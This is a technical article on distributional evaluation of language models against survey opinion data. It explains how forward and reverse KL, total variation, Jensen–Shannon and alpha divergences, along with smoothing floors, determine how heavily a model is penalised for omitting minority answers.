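# How the choice of divergence metric decides whether minority views count in distributional evaluation

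## Comparing a model's answers with a population's answers

Distributional evaluation tests language models on questions that have no correct answer, such as whether a city should close more streets to cars. Researchers give a model a question that many people have already answered, usually in a survey, and compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of the people's answers. The comparison matters to market researchers and social scientists, who have begun to supplement or replace human respondents with simulated ones and need to know whether the simulated answers resemble real ones. It also matters to people who worry that a widely used model may reflect the opinions of only some of its users.

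In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a dataset that later work often reuses, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. A typical question offers a scale of answers from "A great deal" to "Not at all", plus the option of refusing. For each question, they calculated the share of respondents who gave each answer, using the survey's weights to correct for groups that were over- or under-represented. These shares sum to one and form the human distribution, p. If 60% of people give the first answer, 35% the second and 5% the third, then p = (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). They then put the same question to a model and obtained a matching list of probabilities, the model distribution, q. They compared refusals separately because a refusal has no place on the scale.

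### Where the model's distribution comes from

Counting people's answers gives p, apart from sampling error. A model has no comparable group of respondents to count, and researchers get q in three ways, which can give quite different results for the same model and question.

One way to get a model's distribution of answers is to read its token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher labels the answers A, B and C, reads the probabilities of those letters and rescales them to sum to one. Santurkar and colleagues used this method. It takes a single query, and in principle every answer gets at least a small probability. But *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial providers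 return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and others return none. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's interface lists only the top twenty. An answer outside such a list gets a zero in q, the model's distribution, because the interface doesn't report its probability.

Repeated sampling needs no special access. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers, often giving the model a persona (a short description of an invented respondent) with each call. Measuring rare answers this way takes many samples. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used ten samples per question where token probabilities were unavailable. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.05, the chance that ten independent samples all miss it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It takes 59 samples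 to push that chance below 5%, and about 475 to estimate the answer's share with a standard error of one percentage point. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models spread their preferences over 300 airports and judged sampling infeasible at that scale.

Many researchers now ask the model for percentages outright, and it writes something like "A: 60%, B: 35%, C: 5%". One call is enough to record rare answers as well as common ones. However, the reply shows what the model can report about a population, which may differ from how it answers when someone asks it the question directly.

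A model's token probabilities can differ greatly from the percentages it states. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while the percentages the models wrote out were close to it. On opinion questions, GPT-4's token probabilities were further from the human shares than an even split over the answers, and its stated percentages were closer. The pattern has lasted in newer models. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that most general-purpose models describe a population better than they simulate one. Models trained specifically on behavioural data tended to be better at simulating.

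Small shares can disappear when a model picks answers instead of stating probabilities. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4o to sample from (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). It returned the same answer in all 200 calls, so four answers that should have made up 60% of the output never appeared. When asked to write out distributions of this kind, the same model came within about three points of the target on average. The effect was milder on real survey questions, where 57 of 100 pairings of a persona with an OpinionQA question produced the same answer in all 50 calls. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) found that 66 of 128 answer slots stayed empty when simulated respondents picked answers, but none did when the same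 personas gave probabilities.

So an omission, where q gives zero or almost zero probability to an answer some people hold, may result from the method of asking and be weak evidence of what the model has learned. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) offers some evidence that the method matters less, since it found that token probabilities closely tracked repeated sampling on questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. But sampling draws on those probabilities, so the two should agree, and their agreement doesn't show whether either resembles the percentages the model would state.

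The best default at present is probably to use token probabilities for base models, which have only learned to continue text, and stated percentages for models further trained to follow instructions. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) adopted this rule in *SimBench*, a benchmark of 20 datasets. Ahnert and colleagues support using stated percentages for instruction-trained models. They compared eight methods over 32 million simulated survey responses, found that stated distributions matched the human ones best, and advised against token probabilities.

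In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) distinguish a probability for one person's unknown answer from the share of people who give that answer. A 70% probability of "yes" could reflect uncertainty about one person rather than an estimate that 70% of people say yes. Their tests of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option, show that only a check against data can settle whether its probabilities work as population shares. Jev gave 32% for medical-bill debt, compared with 30% in the survey, and 70% for owning a retirement account, compared with 56%.

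### Matching shares, covering views, following a perspective

The aim behind comparing p with q is called distributional pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines it relative to a population that the evaluator names. A model meets the definition if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. The paper also describes two other aims that are easily confused with this one. In Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. In steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a specified perspective.

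*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares three kinds of pluralistic model using the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. The possible positions are to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. A model that covers the range of views presents all three. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, argues consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as residents do.

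A model that meets one of these aims may still fail at the others. A reply that presents three positions may not show the reader that hardly anyone holds one of them. A model whose answers match the population's shares exactly may still give only one position in each reply, so a user who asks once will see one view, probably the most common one.

A perfect match isn't always desirable, either. Sorensen and colleagues list the "proportional nature" of distributional pluralism among its limits, since a common opinion comes up often even when it is harmful. They also ask whose distribution a general-purpose assistant should match, which has no obvious answer. Santurkar and colleagues similarly offered their dataset as a way to find failures of representation, not as a target for developers to optimise.

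### Minority answers and minority groups

A minority answer is an answer that a small share of the population gives, whoever those people are. It may not be the answer that most members of a minority group give. Suppose a city has 1,000 residents, of whom 600 want broad expansion of car-free streets, 350 want exemptions and 50 want to keep current access. Suppose also that 50 of the residents are students, of whom 40 want broad expansion, 8 want exemptions and 2 want to keep current access. Students are a small group, but most of them give the majority answer. A model that omits "keep current access" leaves out the view of 50 residents, or 5% of the city, and only two of them are students.

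A model can also match the overall population exactly while being badly wrong about every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model reverses these percentages. Both the people and the model still split evenly overall, so p and q are identical. No formula that takes only the overall p and q can detect the error. Finding it requires a separate human distribution for each group, with enough respondents to make that distribution reliable. A heavy penalty for omitted answers therefore helps a small group only when its members concentrate on an answer that is rare in the whole population.

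### Two errors of five points

Keep the car-free streets and the 1,000 residents, and consider two models that each get the city slightly wrong.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (p) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Error A (q) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Error B (q) | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Both models overstate support for broad expansion by five points. In error A, those points come from the least common answer, which falls to zero. In error B, they come from the middle answer, and the least common answer's share is exactly right. Whether error A counts as worse than error B depends on the divergence metric.

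If the city council wants an estimate of opinion, which error is worse depends on what the council wants to learn. Broad expansion actually leads exemptions by 25 points. Error A makes the lead 30 points and Error B makes it 35, so Error B is worse for comparing the two most common answers. But the council may care more about whether anyone opposes expansion. In the population, 95% want some form of it. Error B preserves that figure, while Error A raises it to 100%.

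When simulated residents stand in for respondents, Error A is plainly worse. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, say that typical uses of simulated populations include piloting a survey and probing the reactions of people who are hard to recruit. If a researcher draws 1,000 simulated residents under Error B, about 50 will want to keep current access, and the researcher can try out a follow-up question on them. Under Error A none will, however many residents the researcher draws. A researcher who learns the true shares can also correct Error B by counting each supporter of broad expansion as 0.92 of a person and each supporter of exemptions as 1.17. Reweighting cannot correct Error A, because there are no supporters of current access to weight. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about calibration in general, which can move probability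 among answers that are present but cannot bring back a missing one.

(Getting every share right would still not be enough here. Kumagae and Kaneko compared people's complete sets of answers to 100 questions, in two US surveys, with those of simulated respondents from six models. Every model left some human respondents unusually far from their nearest simulated counterpart, and correcting the answer shares question by question narrowed the gap without closing it.)

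Now suppose the city wants to make views visible, say with a tool that briefs residents before a public meeting. Error B keeps all three positions in the right order of support, so it is barely an error for this purpose. Error A omits a position that 5% of residents hold. Whether that is a failure depends on first deciding which positions deserve to be included. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree", and it is unclear whether 5% is a significant swath. If the third answer had been abusive or factually wrong, the designers might have left it out on purpose.

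An evaluation that reports one score has to settle all this in advance, because the score comes from a divergence. A divergence is a function that takes two distributions, p and q, and returns zero when they are identical and a positive number when they differ. Swapping p and q can change the result. Any divergence puts Error A and Error B on a single scale, so it fixes how much error on the common answers counts the same as losing an answer that 5% of people give. This weighting comes from the formula rather than the data, and published benchmarks use different formulas. A divergence's omission penalty is the amount it adds to the score when a model omits an answer that a given share of people give.

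## KL divergence in each direction

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions answer by answer, through the ratio of their shares. It has two directions, depending on which distribution goes on top of the ratio:

- forward KL, from humans to model, is the sum over all answers of p × log(p/q);
- reverse KL, from model to humans, is the sum over all answers of q × log(q/p).

KL divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). It has no upper limit in either direction.

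*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (Mourtada, 2025) gives the usual convention for shares of zero. A term is zero if the share in the numerator is zero, and infinite if only the share in the denominator is zero.

In the car-free streets example, residents split 60%, 35% and 5%, while error A gives (65%, 35%, 0) and error B gives (65%, 30%, 5%). The forward KL of error B is 0.60 × log(0.60/0.65) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.30) + 0, which is −0.048 + 0.054, or about 0.006 nats. The forward KL of error A is infinite because it includes the term 0.05 × log(0.05/0). The reverse KL of error A is 0.65 × log(0.65/0.60) + 0 + 0, or about 0.052 nats, and that of error B is 0.052 − 0.046, or about 0.006 nats.

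Some of these terms are negative, which makes it hard to see how much each answer contributes to the divergence. Mourtada adds q − p to each forward term. The reverse version adds p − q. These additions make every term zero or greater, and they don't change the total because both distributions sum to one.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
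| Error A, forward KL | 0.002 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Error A, reverse KL | 0.002 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Error B, forward KL | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Error B, reverse KL | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.006 |

The two directions of KL divergence differ mainly in how they treat an omitted answer. Under reverse KL, each answer contributes q × log(q/p) − q + p, which reduces to p when q is zero. Omitting an answer with share e therefore adds e to the divergence, plus a small amount for the probability moved to other answers.

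Reverse KL still gives omissions a real penalty. It scores error A nine times as high as error B, because an error of size d on a common answer with share p adds only about d²/2p, which is tiny when d is small. But the penalty for an omission can't exceed roughly the omitted answer's share. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse KL as "relatively indifferent" to missing whole regions of the target distribution, which seems about right.

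The two directions differ because they average over different sets of answers. Forward KL averages over residents' answers, comparing the probability the model gave each answer with its true share. One resident in twenty wants to keep current access, so under error A this average includes an answer to which the model gave zero probability. Reverse KL averages over the model's answers, so it leaves out any answer the model never gives.

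The penalties are reversed when the model gives an answer that no person gave. If no resident wants to ban cars from the whole city but a model assigns that answer 5%, the answer adds 0.05 to forward KL and makes reverse KL infinite. In practice, reverse KL becomes infinite whenever a questionnaire offers an option that no respondent chose and the model assigns it 1%.

When researchers read token probabilities, few models assign an answer a probability of exactly zero, so it also matters how the penalty grows as the probability approaches zero. In the next table, 5% of people give the minority answer, the model assigns it a lower probability, and the other answers keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the human data.

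| Model's share for the minority answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 0.5% | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| 0.05% | 0.182 | 0.048 |
| 0.005% | 0.297 | 0.051 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.051 |

Halving the model's probability for the minority answer raises forward and reverse KL by about the same amount. Once that probability falls below half a percent, reverse KL levels off, while forward KL rises by about 0.115 nats with each further tenfold drop.

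A benchmark can use forward KL without naming it. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) scored image models by cross-entropy against labels that many people gave to the same pictures. Cross-entropy from humans to model is forward KL plus the entropy of the human labels, which is the same for every model, so the two measures rank models identically and become infinite in the same cases. Cross-entropy is also the average of the logarithmic score used in forecasting, with people's answers as the outcomes. Because of the added entropy, even a good model will not score near zero. In that test, two independent groups of people scored 0.55 nats against each other.

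### A benchmark that chose KL to expose neglected answers

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis, builds a benchmark from the World Values Survey and applies it to PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Johnson calculated two distances between the model and each country, and made forward KL the primary one because it heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people choose. In her example, a question on whether abortion is justifiable, 12% of French respondents chose "always justifiable", but the larger PaLM model gave that answer a probability of only 0.5%.

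For that answer, p is 0.12 and q is 0.005, so its term in KL(p‖q) is 0.12 × log(0.12/0.005), or 0.38 nats. Adding q − p to each term keeps it from going negative without changing the total, and this answer's term becomes 0.27. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, so the same answer contributes half of 0.115, or 0.058.

The KL and TV contributions are on different scales, so it helps to compare each with its value for an equally large error on a common answer. Suppose 60% of people give some answer and the model gives it 48.5%. The gap is still 11.5 points and TV still adds 0.058, but KL adds only 0.013. Forward KL therefore penalizes the gap on the neglected French answer about twenty times as much as the same gap on a majority answer, while TV penalizes both equally. If PaLM had given "always justifiable" 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the KL contribution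 would have doubled, while the TV contribution would have risen by 4%.

Johnson's second distance was the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation (TV). She sensibly suggests reading the two distances together. This takes little extra work, and a gap between them helps show whether a mismatch is spread across the answers or concentrated in minority ones.

No metric can detect that a minority answer is missing once an evaluator has merged it into a larger category. In Johnson's thesis, this happened to the answer "always justifiable" on the abortion question. The survey uses a ten-point scale, but PaLM's probabilities over ten points were noisy, and Johnson collapsed the scale to "justifiable" and "not justifiable" for the published results.

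In some cases PaLM gave near-zero probability to any answer containing the word "rather", whatever the question was about. Forward KL is sensitive to very small probabilities regardless of their cause, so it would have counted this effect of wording as a neglected opinion. Johnson corrected for it by dividing each answer's probability by the probability the model gave to the same words in a neutral context, then rescaling.

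### What a floor does

An infinite score is awkward to average or plot, so most researchers add a small probability, a floor, to every answer before calculating KL. The floor then determines the penalty for omitting an answer. If a model omits an answer with share e and the floor is f, forward KL is close to e × (log(e/f) − 1) when e is small. Making the floor ten times smaller adds 2.3 × e to the score.

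Suppose 95% of people answer yes to a question, 5% answer no, and a model always says yes. The model's forward KL is about 0.49 nats with a floor of 0.000001, but about 0.04 with a floor of 0.01. A second model gives "no" a probability of 30%, six times the true share, and scores about 0.20 with either floor. The model that omits the minority answer therefore scores worse than the second model under the small floor and better under the large one. The order switches at a floor of about 0.0003, and a reader who isn't told the benchmark's floor can't know whether it was above or below that.

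Published settings vary far more than that. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles a model states with the ones its choices reveal, adds 0.001 to the denominator and uses base-10 logarithms. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) adds 10⁻⁸ to both distributions, rescales them and reports the result in bits. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 survey respondents and adds 10⁻⁹ to the count for each answer, which is equivalent to adding 10⁻¹¹ to each answer's share. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compares five-point ratings using a formula with no floor.

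Applied to the model that always says yes, those settings give the following scores (taking the logarithms of Wang and colleagues to be natural ones):

| Setting | Score in its own units | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Revisited* | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* | 1.04 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.07 | 1.07 |
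| *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* | infinite | infinite |

Adding a floor of 0.01 to both distributions instead of only the model's raises the score from 0.042 to 0.058, because the floor also enlarges the human minority.

The floor can account for most of a published score. Wang and colleagues tested ways of simulating respondents to Understanding Society, a UK household survey. Their simplest baseline gives the model no information about the respondent and always takes its most likely answer, so all 100 simulated people answer a question identically. With Llama-3.1-8B, that baseline scored 15.4. Their method, LifeMem, which gives each simulated person a memory of life events, scored 3.5.

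With a floor of a hundred-billionth, each percentage point of people whose answer never appears adds roughly a quarter of a nat to the KL score. The baseline's 15.4 is mostly the share of people whose answers are missing, multiplied by a constant set by the floor. With a floor of 0.001, the same answers would have scored about 4 at most. LifeMem's lead is probably real, since it also came first on two measures of diversity that need no floor. But the size of the lead in nats means little and isn't comparable with KL scores from other papers.

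Rankings sometimes stay the same when the smoothing floor changes. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) recalculated its rankings with smoothing constants from 0.00000001 to 0.01. One measure kept exactly the same order. Another measure's order shifted under heavy smoothing, and in one case its rank correlation with the baseline was 0.89. Running a benchmark at two or three floors takes seconds, and evaluators should report any change in the order of models.

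When q comes from repeated sampling, a less arbitrary choice is the Laplace estimator, which Mourtada studies and which adds one to the count of every answer. A model that says yes 100 times out of 100 then gets 1/102 for "no", and one that says yes 1,000 times out of 1,000 gets 1/1,002. Forward KL in the example is 0.04 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The penalty rises as the evidence of omission gets stronger, as an evaluator would want. Neither this rule nor a related one that adds a half fits stated percentages, where there are no counts. A model that writes "0%" may have rounded down from 0.4%, so a floor of a few tenths of a percent is defensible there, though it keeps the penalty for omission small.

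### Whether one rare answer should dominate an average

The usual objection to forward KL is that an answer chosen by very few respondents can dominate the average over a whole benchmark. The economist Reinhard Selten raised the same objection to the logarithmic score. This is correct when the model's probabilities have no floor. If one respondent in a thousand misreads a question and picks an answer to which the model assigns zero probability, the model's average divergence is infinite, however well it did on other questions.

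Even if a model's true probabilities match the human shares exactly, its average KL(human‖model) can be infinite when those probabilities are estimated from samples. Suppose a researcher draws 100 samples for each of 100 questions, and each question has an answer that 5% of people give. The chance that at least one of those minority answers never appears in the samples for its question is about 45%, and one missing answer is enough to make the average infinite.

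A floor makes the objection much weaker for very rare answers. At a floor of a billionth, omitting an answer that 0.1% of people give adds 0.013 nats to the divergence, about as much as making error B twice. But error A, which omits a 5% answer, adds 0.84 nats at that floor, more than making error B on 99 other questions. A penalty that large is hard to defend if the benchmark is supposed to show how well a model estimates public opinion, but easier if researchers will use the model to simulate respondents, because they can't recover a missing answer by reweighting.

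The most common reply to the objection is to use a larger probability floor. This works, but it only changes how much omissions count relative to other errors.

Evaluators who report the median score across questions instead of the mean can miss the omissions they chose forward KL to catch. They might prefer the median because it is finite as long as fewer than half the scores are infinite, and a few extreme scores can't move it much. But if a model omits a minority answer on 40 out of 100 questions and does very well on the other 60, its median can look excellent.

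Reporting the infinities separately seems better. The evaluator reports how many questions had an answer the model omitted and what share of respondents gave the omitted answers, then averages forward KL over the remaining questions. Readers can then decide how much the omissions matter. A model that omits more answers has more of its worst questions excluded from its average, so a fair comparison uses only the questions on which no model omitted an answer. The count also needs a threshold, because a model that gives an answer a token probability of one in ten million has omitted it for any practical purpose.

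Comparing each distribution with an average of the two also avoids the problem of zeros, because the average is positive wherever either distribution is. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses this method, and Lee's 1997 thesis, *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, listed comparison with averages as a way around this problem with KL.

### A dial between the two directions

Forward and reverse KL are the two ends of a continuous family, the alpha divergences. In the version that Kruszewski and colleagues use, a setting α between 0 and 1 gives

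D = [1 − sum of q^α × p^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)]

The α-divergence becomes forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. At α = 0.5, it is a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. An omitted answer with share e adds e/α to the divergence, and an invented answer to which the model gives a share x adds x/(1−α).

| α | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 (forward KL) | infinite | 0.006 |
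| 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 (Hellinger) | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| approaching 1 (reverse KL) | 0.052 | 0.006 |

Changing α barely affects the score for Error B, because every divergence in the family treats small errors on common answers in nearly the same way. It does change the penalty for leaving an answer out. An evaluator who thinks this penalty should be ten times the missing share can set α to 0.1 and report that choice, without using a floor. This is more transparent than forward KL with a floor, because readers can work out the penalty from α.

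The α-divergence is still sensitive to very small probabilities, however. At α = 0.1, the penalty for an answer with a 5% share is 0.50 if the model assigns it zero probability but only 0.22 if the model assigns it 0.005%. At α = 0.5, the two penalties are 0.100 and 0.094, so the difference between zero and 0.005% hardly matters, but the penalty for omitting an answer falls to twice its share.

The Rényi divergences are the same family in a different form. They take the logarithm of the sum in the formula above, as *AMiD* (2025) explains, so with matching settings they always rank models the same way on a single question, though rankings based on averages over many questions can differ. *AMiD* runs α from −1 to 1 and Kruszewski and colleagues run it from 0 to 1, so "alpha divergence with α = 0.5" is ambiguous unless the formula is given with it. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*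 (2026) uses a weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also runs from forward to reverse KL once it is rescaled at the ends.

### Reverse KL in training

Developers use KL divergence to train models as well as to score them, and the direction may affect which answers a model omits. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses, a reward function is fitted to their choices, and the model learns to produce responses with high reward. A penalty, reverse KL multiplied by a strength β, keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that maximising reward with this penalty is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to a target distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability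 times exp(reward/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, showed that if a share p of raters prefers one of two responses, the best possible model under this objective gives that response a probability proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that favours neither response, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%, and a 60/40 split becomes about 98% to 2%.

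Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) disagree about the role of direction. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they show that a forward-KL penalty can also produce a model with one dominant response, and that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than its direction. With β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses that started out equally likely makes one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, a response that was rare in the reference model stays just as rare relative to the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

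The formula from Slocum and colleagues fits this second reading better than their own interpretation. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 restores the 80/20 split, so a stronger penalty means less concentration. Their more specific complaint still holds, because a single β controls both how varied the model's responses are and how closely it follows the reference model, and a developer may want to set these separately. Their method allows this by splitting the penalty into two terms.

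Direction seems to matter when a model is trained towards a fixed target that it can't match exactly. Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, at various settings of α. Models trained at settings near forward KL solved the most problems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained near reverse KL were right more often on a single attempt. Variety isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results on mathematics with a reverse-KL penalty, probably because forward KL kept the model's output more varied than the task needed.

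*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, minimises forward KL. This gives some reason to expect a model fine-tuned on people's survey answers to omit fewer answers than one that has only had preference training. The target in preference training is a reweighted version of the model's earlier behaviour, not a human population, so the direction used in training doesn't settle which direction an evaluation should use. But if preference training has pushed rare answers close to zero, reverse KL will penalise the model for this by little more than those answers' combined share of human responses.

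## Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Most benchmarks that avoid KL divergence use total variation (TV) or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. Both are finite for any pair of distributions, so neither needs a floor. They differ a good deal in how much a missing answer counts compared with other mistakes.

### Total variation counts people

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of |p − q| over the answers. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. In the car-free streets example, residents split 60%, 35% and 5%. Error A gives 65%, 35% and 0%, and error B gives 65%, 30% and 5%. Each error changes two of the shares by 0.05 and leaves the third unchanged, so TV is 0.05 for both.

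The formula halves the sum because every percentage point missing from one answer is added to another, so the sum counts it twice. TV is therefore the share of simulated residents who would have to change their answers for the totals to be correct. Under either error, that is 50 out of 1,000. They would switch to "keep current access" under error A and to "expand with exemptions" under error B, but TV depends only on how many switch. If a model starts from the correct shares and moves a minority answer's entire share e to other answers, TV is exactly e.

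When a model already has other errors, omitting an answer can leave TV unchanged. Error B understates support for exemptions by five points. If the developer moves the 5% for current access to exemptions, the result is error A. The model now omits current access but is accurate on exemptions, and the two changes cancel out in TV.

TV gives every resident equal weight, so undercounting 50 people adds the same penalty whatever they think, whereas forward KL gives far more weight per person to those who hold a neglected answer. Equal weighting seems reasonable for estimating public opinion. It is harder to defend for simulation, where reweighting can make up for losing 50 of the 350 people who want exemptions but not for losing all 50 who want to keep current access.

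### Jensen–Shannon divergence separates the two errors

The JS divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, m, which is the average of p and q for each answer:

JS = ½ × KL(p‖m) + ½ × KL(q‖m)

The midpoint keeps every term finite. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that JS never exceeds log 2, which is 1 bit or about 0.69 nats. All JS values below are in bits, so they range from 0 to 1, as TV does.

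The midpoint m between the residents' distribution p and error A's distribution q is (0.625, 0.35, 0.025). KL(p‖m) is 0.60 × log₂(0.60/0.625) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.025), which is −0.035 + 0.050, or about 0.015. KL(q‖m) is 0.65 × log₂(0.65/0.625), or about 0.037. Their average, the JS divergence, is 0.0257 bits. The same calculation for error B gives 0.0021 bits, so error A's JS divergence is twelve times as high as error B's.

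The omitted answer's contribution explains the gap. If its share is e in p and zero in q, its midpoint is e/2. It adds e × log₂(e ÷ (e/2)) = e to KL(p‖m) and nothing to KL(q‖m), so averaging the two gives e/2. The same figure follows from *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), which writes JS as a sum of p × f(q/p) over the answers, where f(0) = ½.

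A small shift on an answer that both distributions support adds much less to JS divergence than an omission does. If the model gives a common answer a share that differs by d from its true share p, the answer adds about 0.18 × d²/p bits, because the terms proportional to d cancel when JS averages the two KL terms. Halving a shift therefore cuts its contribution to a quarter (a second-order effect), whereas halving an omission only halves its contribution (a first-order effect).

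This shows how much of one kind of error gives the same JS as a given amount of the other. In the next table, 60% of residents want broad expansion, a small share want to keep current access, and the rest want exemptions. The model omits the current-access answer and adds its share to broad expansion. The last column gives the number of percentage points that a model with no omissions would have to move from exemptions to broad expansion to get the same JS.

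| Share of the omitted answer | TV | JS (bits) | Shift between common answers with the same JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.0257 | 16 points |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0050 | 8 points |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 2.6 points |

Under TV, the last column would read 5, 1 and 0.1 points. By this comparison, JS is about three times as strict as TV about omitting a 5% answer and about 26 times as strict about omitting a 0.1% answer, even though its omission penalties look smaller.

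JS also responds differently as a minority answer becomes rarer in the model's output. In the example below, 5% of people give the minority answer, the model gives it less often, and the other answers keep their relative proportions.

| Model's share for the minority answer | TV | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| 0.5% | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| 0.05% | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| 0.005% | 0.050 | 0.025 |
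| 0 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Halving the answer's share incurs half of the full omission penalty under TV but only an eighth under JS. Most of the JS penalty comes when the model has nearly lost the answer. It then levels off, so giving the answer 0.005% incurs almost the same penalty as giving it nothing. For an evaluator who cares about omission, this is an advantage over forward KL, whose score in such cases depends mostly on the floor.

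*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* gives bounds on JS in terms of TV. Converted to bits, they put JS between 0.72 × TV² and TV. At a TV of 0.05, the bounds are 0.0018 and 0.05. Error B is near the lower bound, and error A is about halfway between the two. A model could reach the upper bound by replacing "keep current access" with a demand to ban all cars, which no resident made. The omission and the invention would each add 0.025 to JS.

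### Divergence or distance

Many benchmarks report the square root of the JS divergence, called the JS distance. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), which compares models with survey respondents in many countries, measures similarity as 1 minus the JS distance. On that measure, error A scores 0.84 and error B scores 0.95.

Taking the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence never changes which of two models is closer on a single question, but it enlarges small penalties. Omitting an answer with share e from an otherwise accurate distribution gives a distance of about √(e/2), which is 0.16 for a 5% answer, 0.07 for a 1% answer and 0.02 for a 0.1% answer.

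The penalty for omitting a minority answer is then smaller when the model is already inaccurate on the rest of the question. Suppose the omission adds 0.025 bits to the JS divergence. If the divergence was zero before, the JS distance rises by 0.158. If the divergence was already 0.1, the distance rises from 0.316 to 0.354, an increase of 0.037, or about a quarter as much.

The choice of metric can also change how models rank when their scores are averaged over many questions. Suppose one model makes error A on all ten questions in a set. A second model matches the human distribution exactly on nine, but on the tenth, a yes-or-no question where 90% of people say yes, it gives yes a probability of only 10%.

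| | Mean TV | Mean JS divergence | Mean JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error A on all ten questions | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.160 |
| One question reversed, nine perfect | 0.080 | 0.053 | 0.073 |

The model that omits an answer every time scores better on the Jensen–Shannon divergence but clearly worse on its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. An evaluator worried about habitual omission should probably prefer the distance, though the square root also enlarges small errors of every other kind, including noise from a limited sample of respondents.

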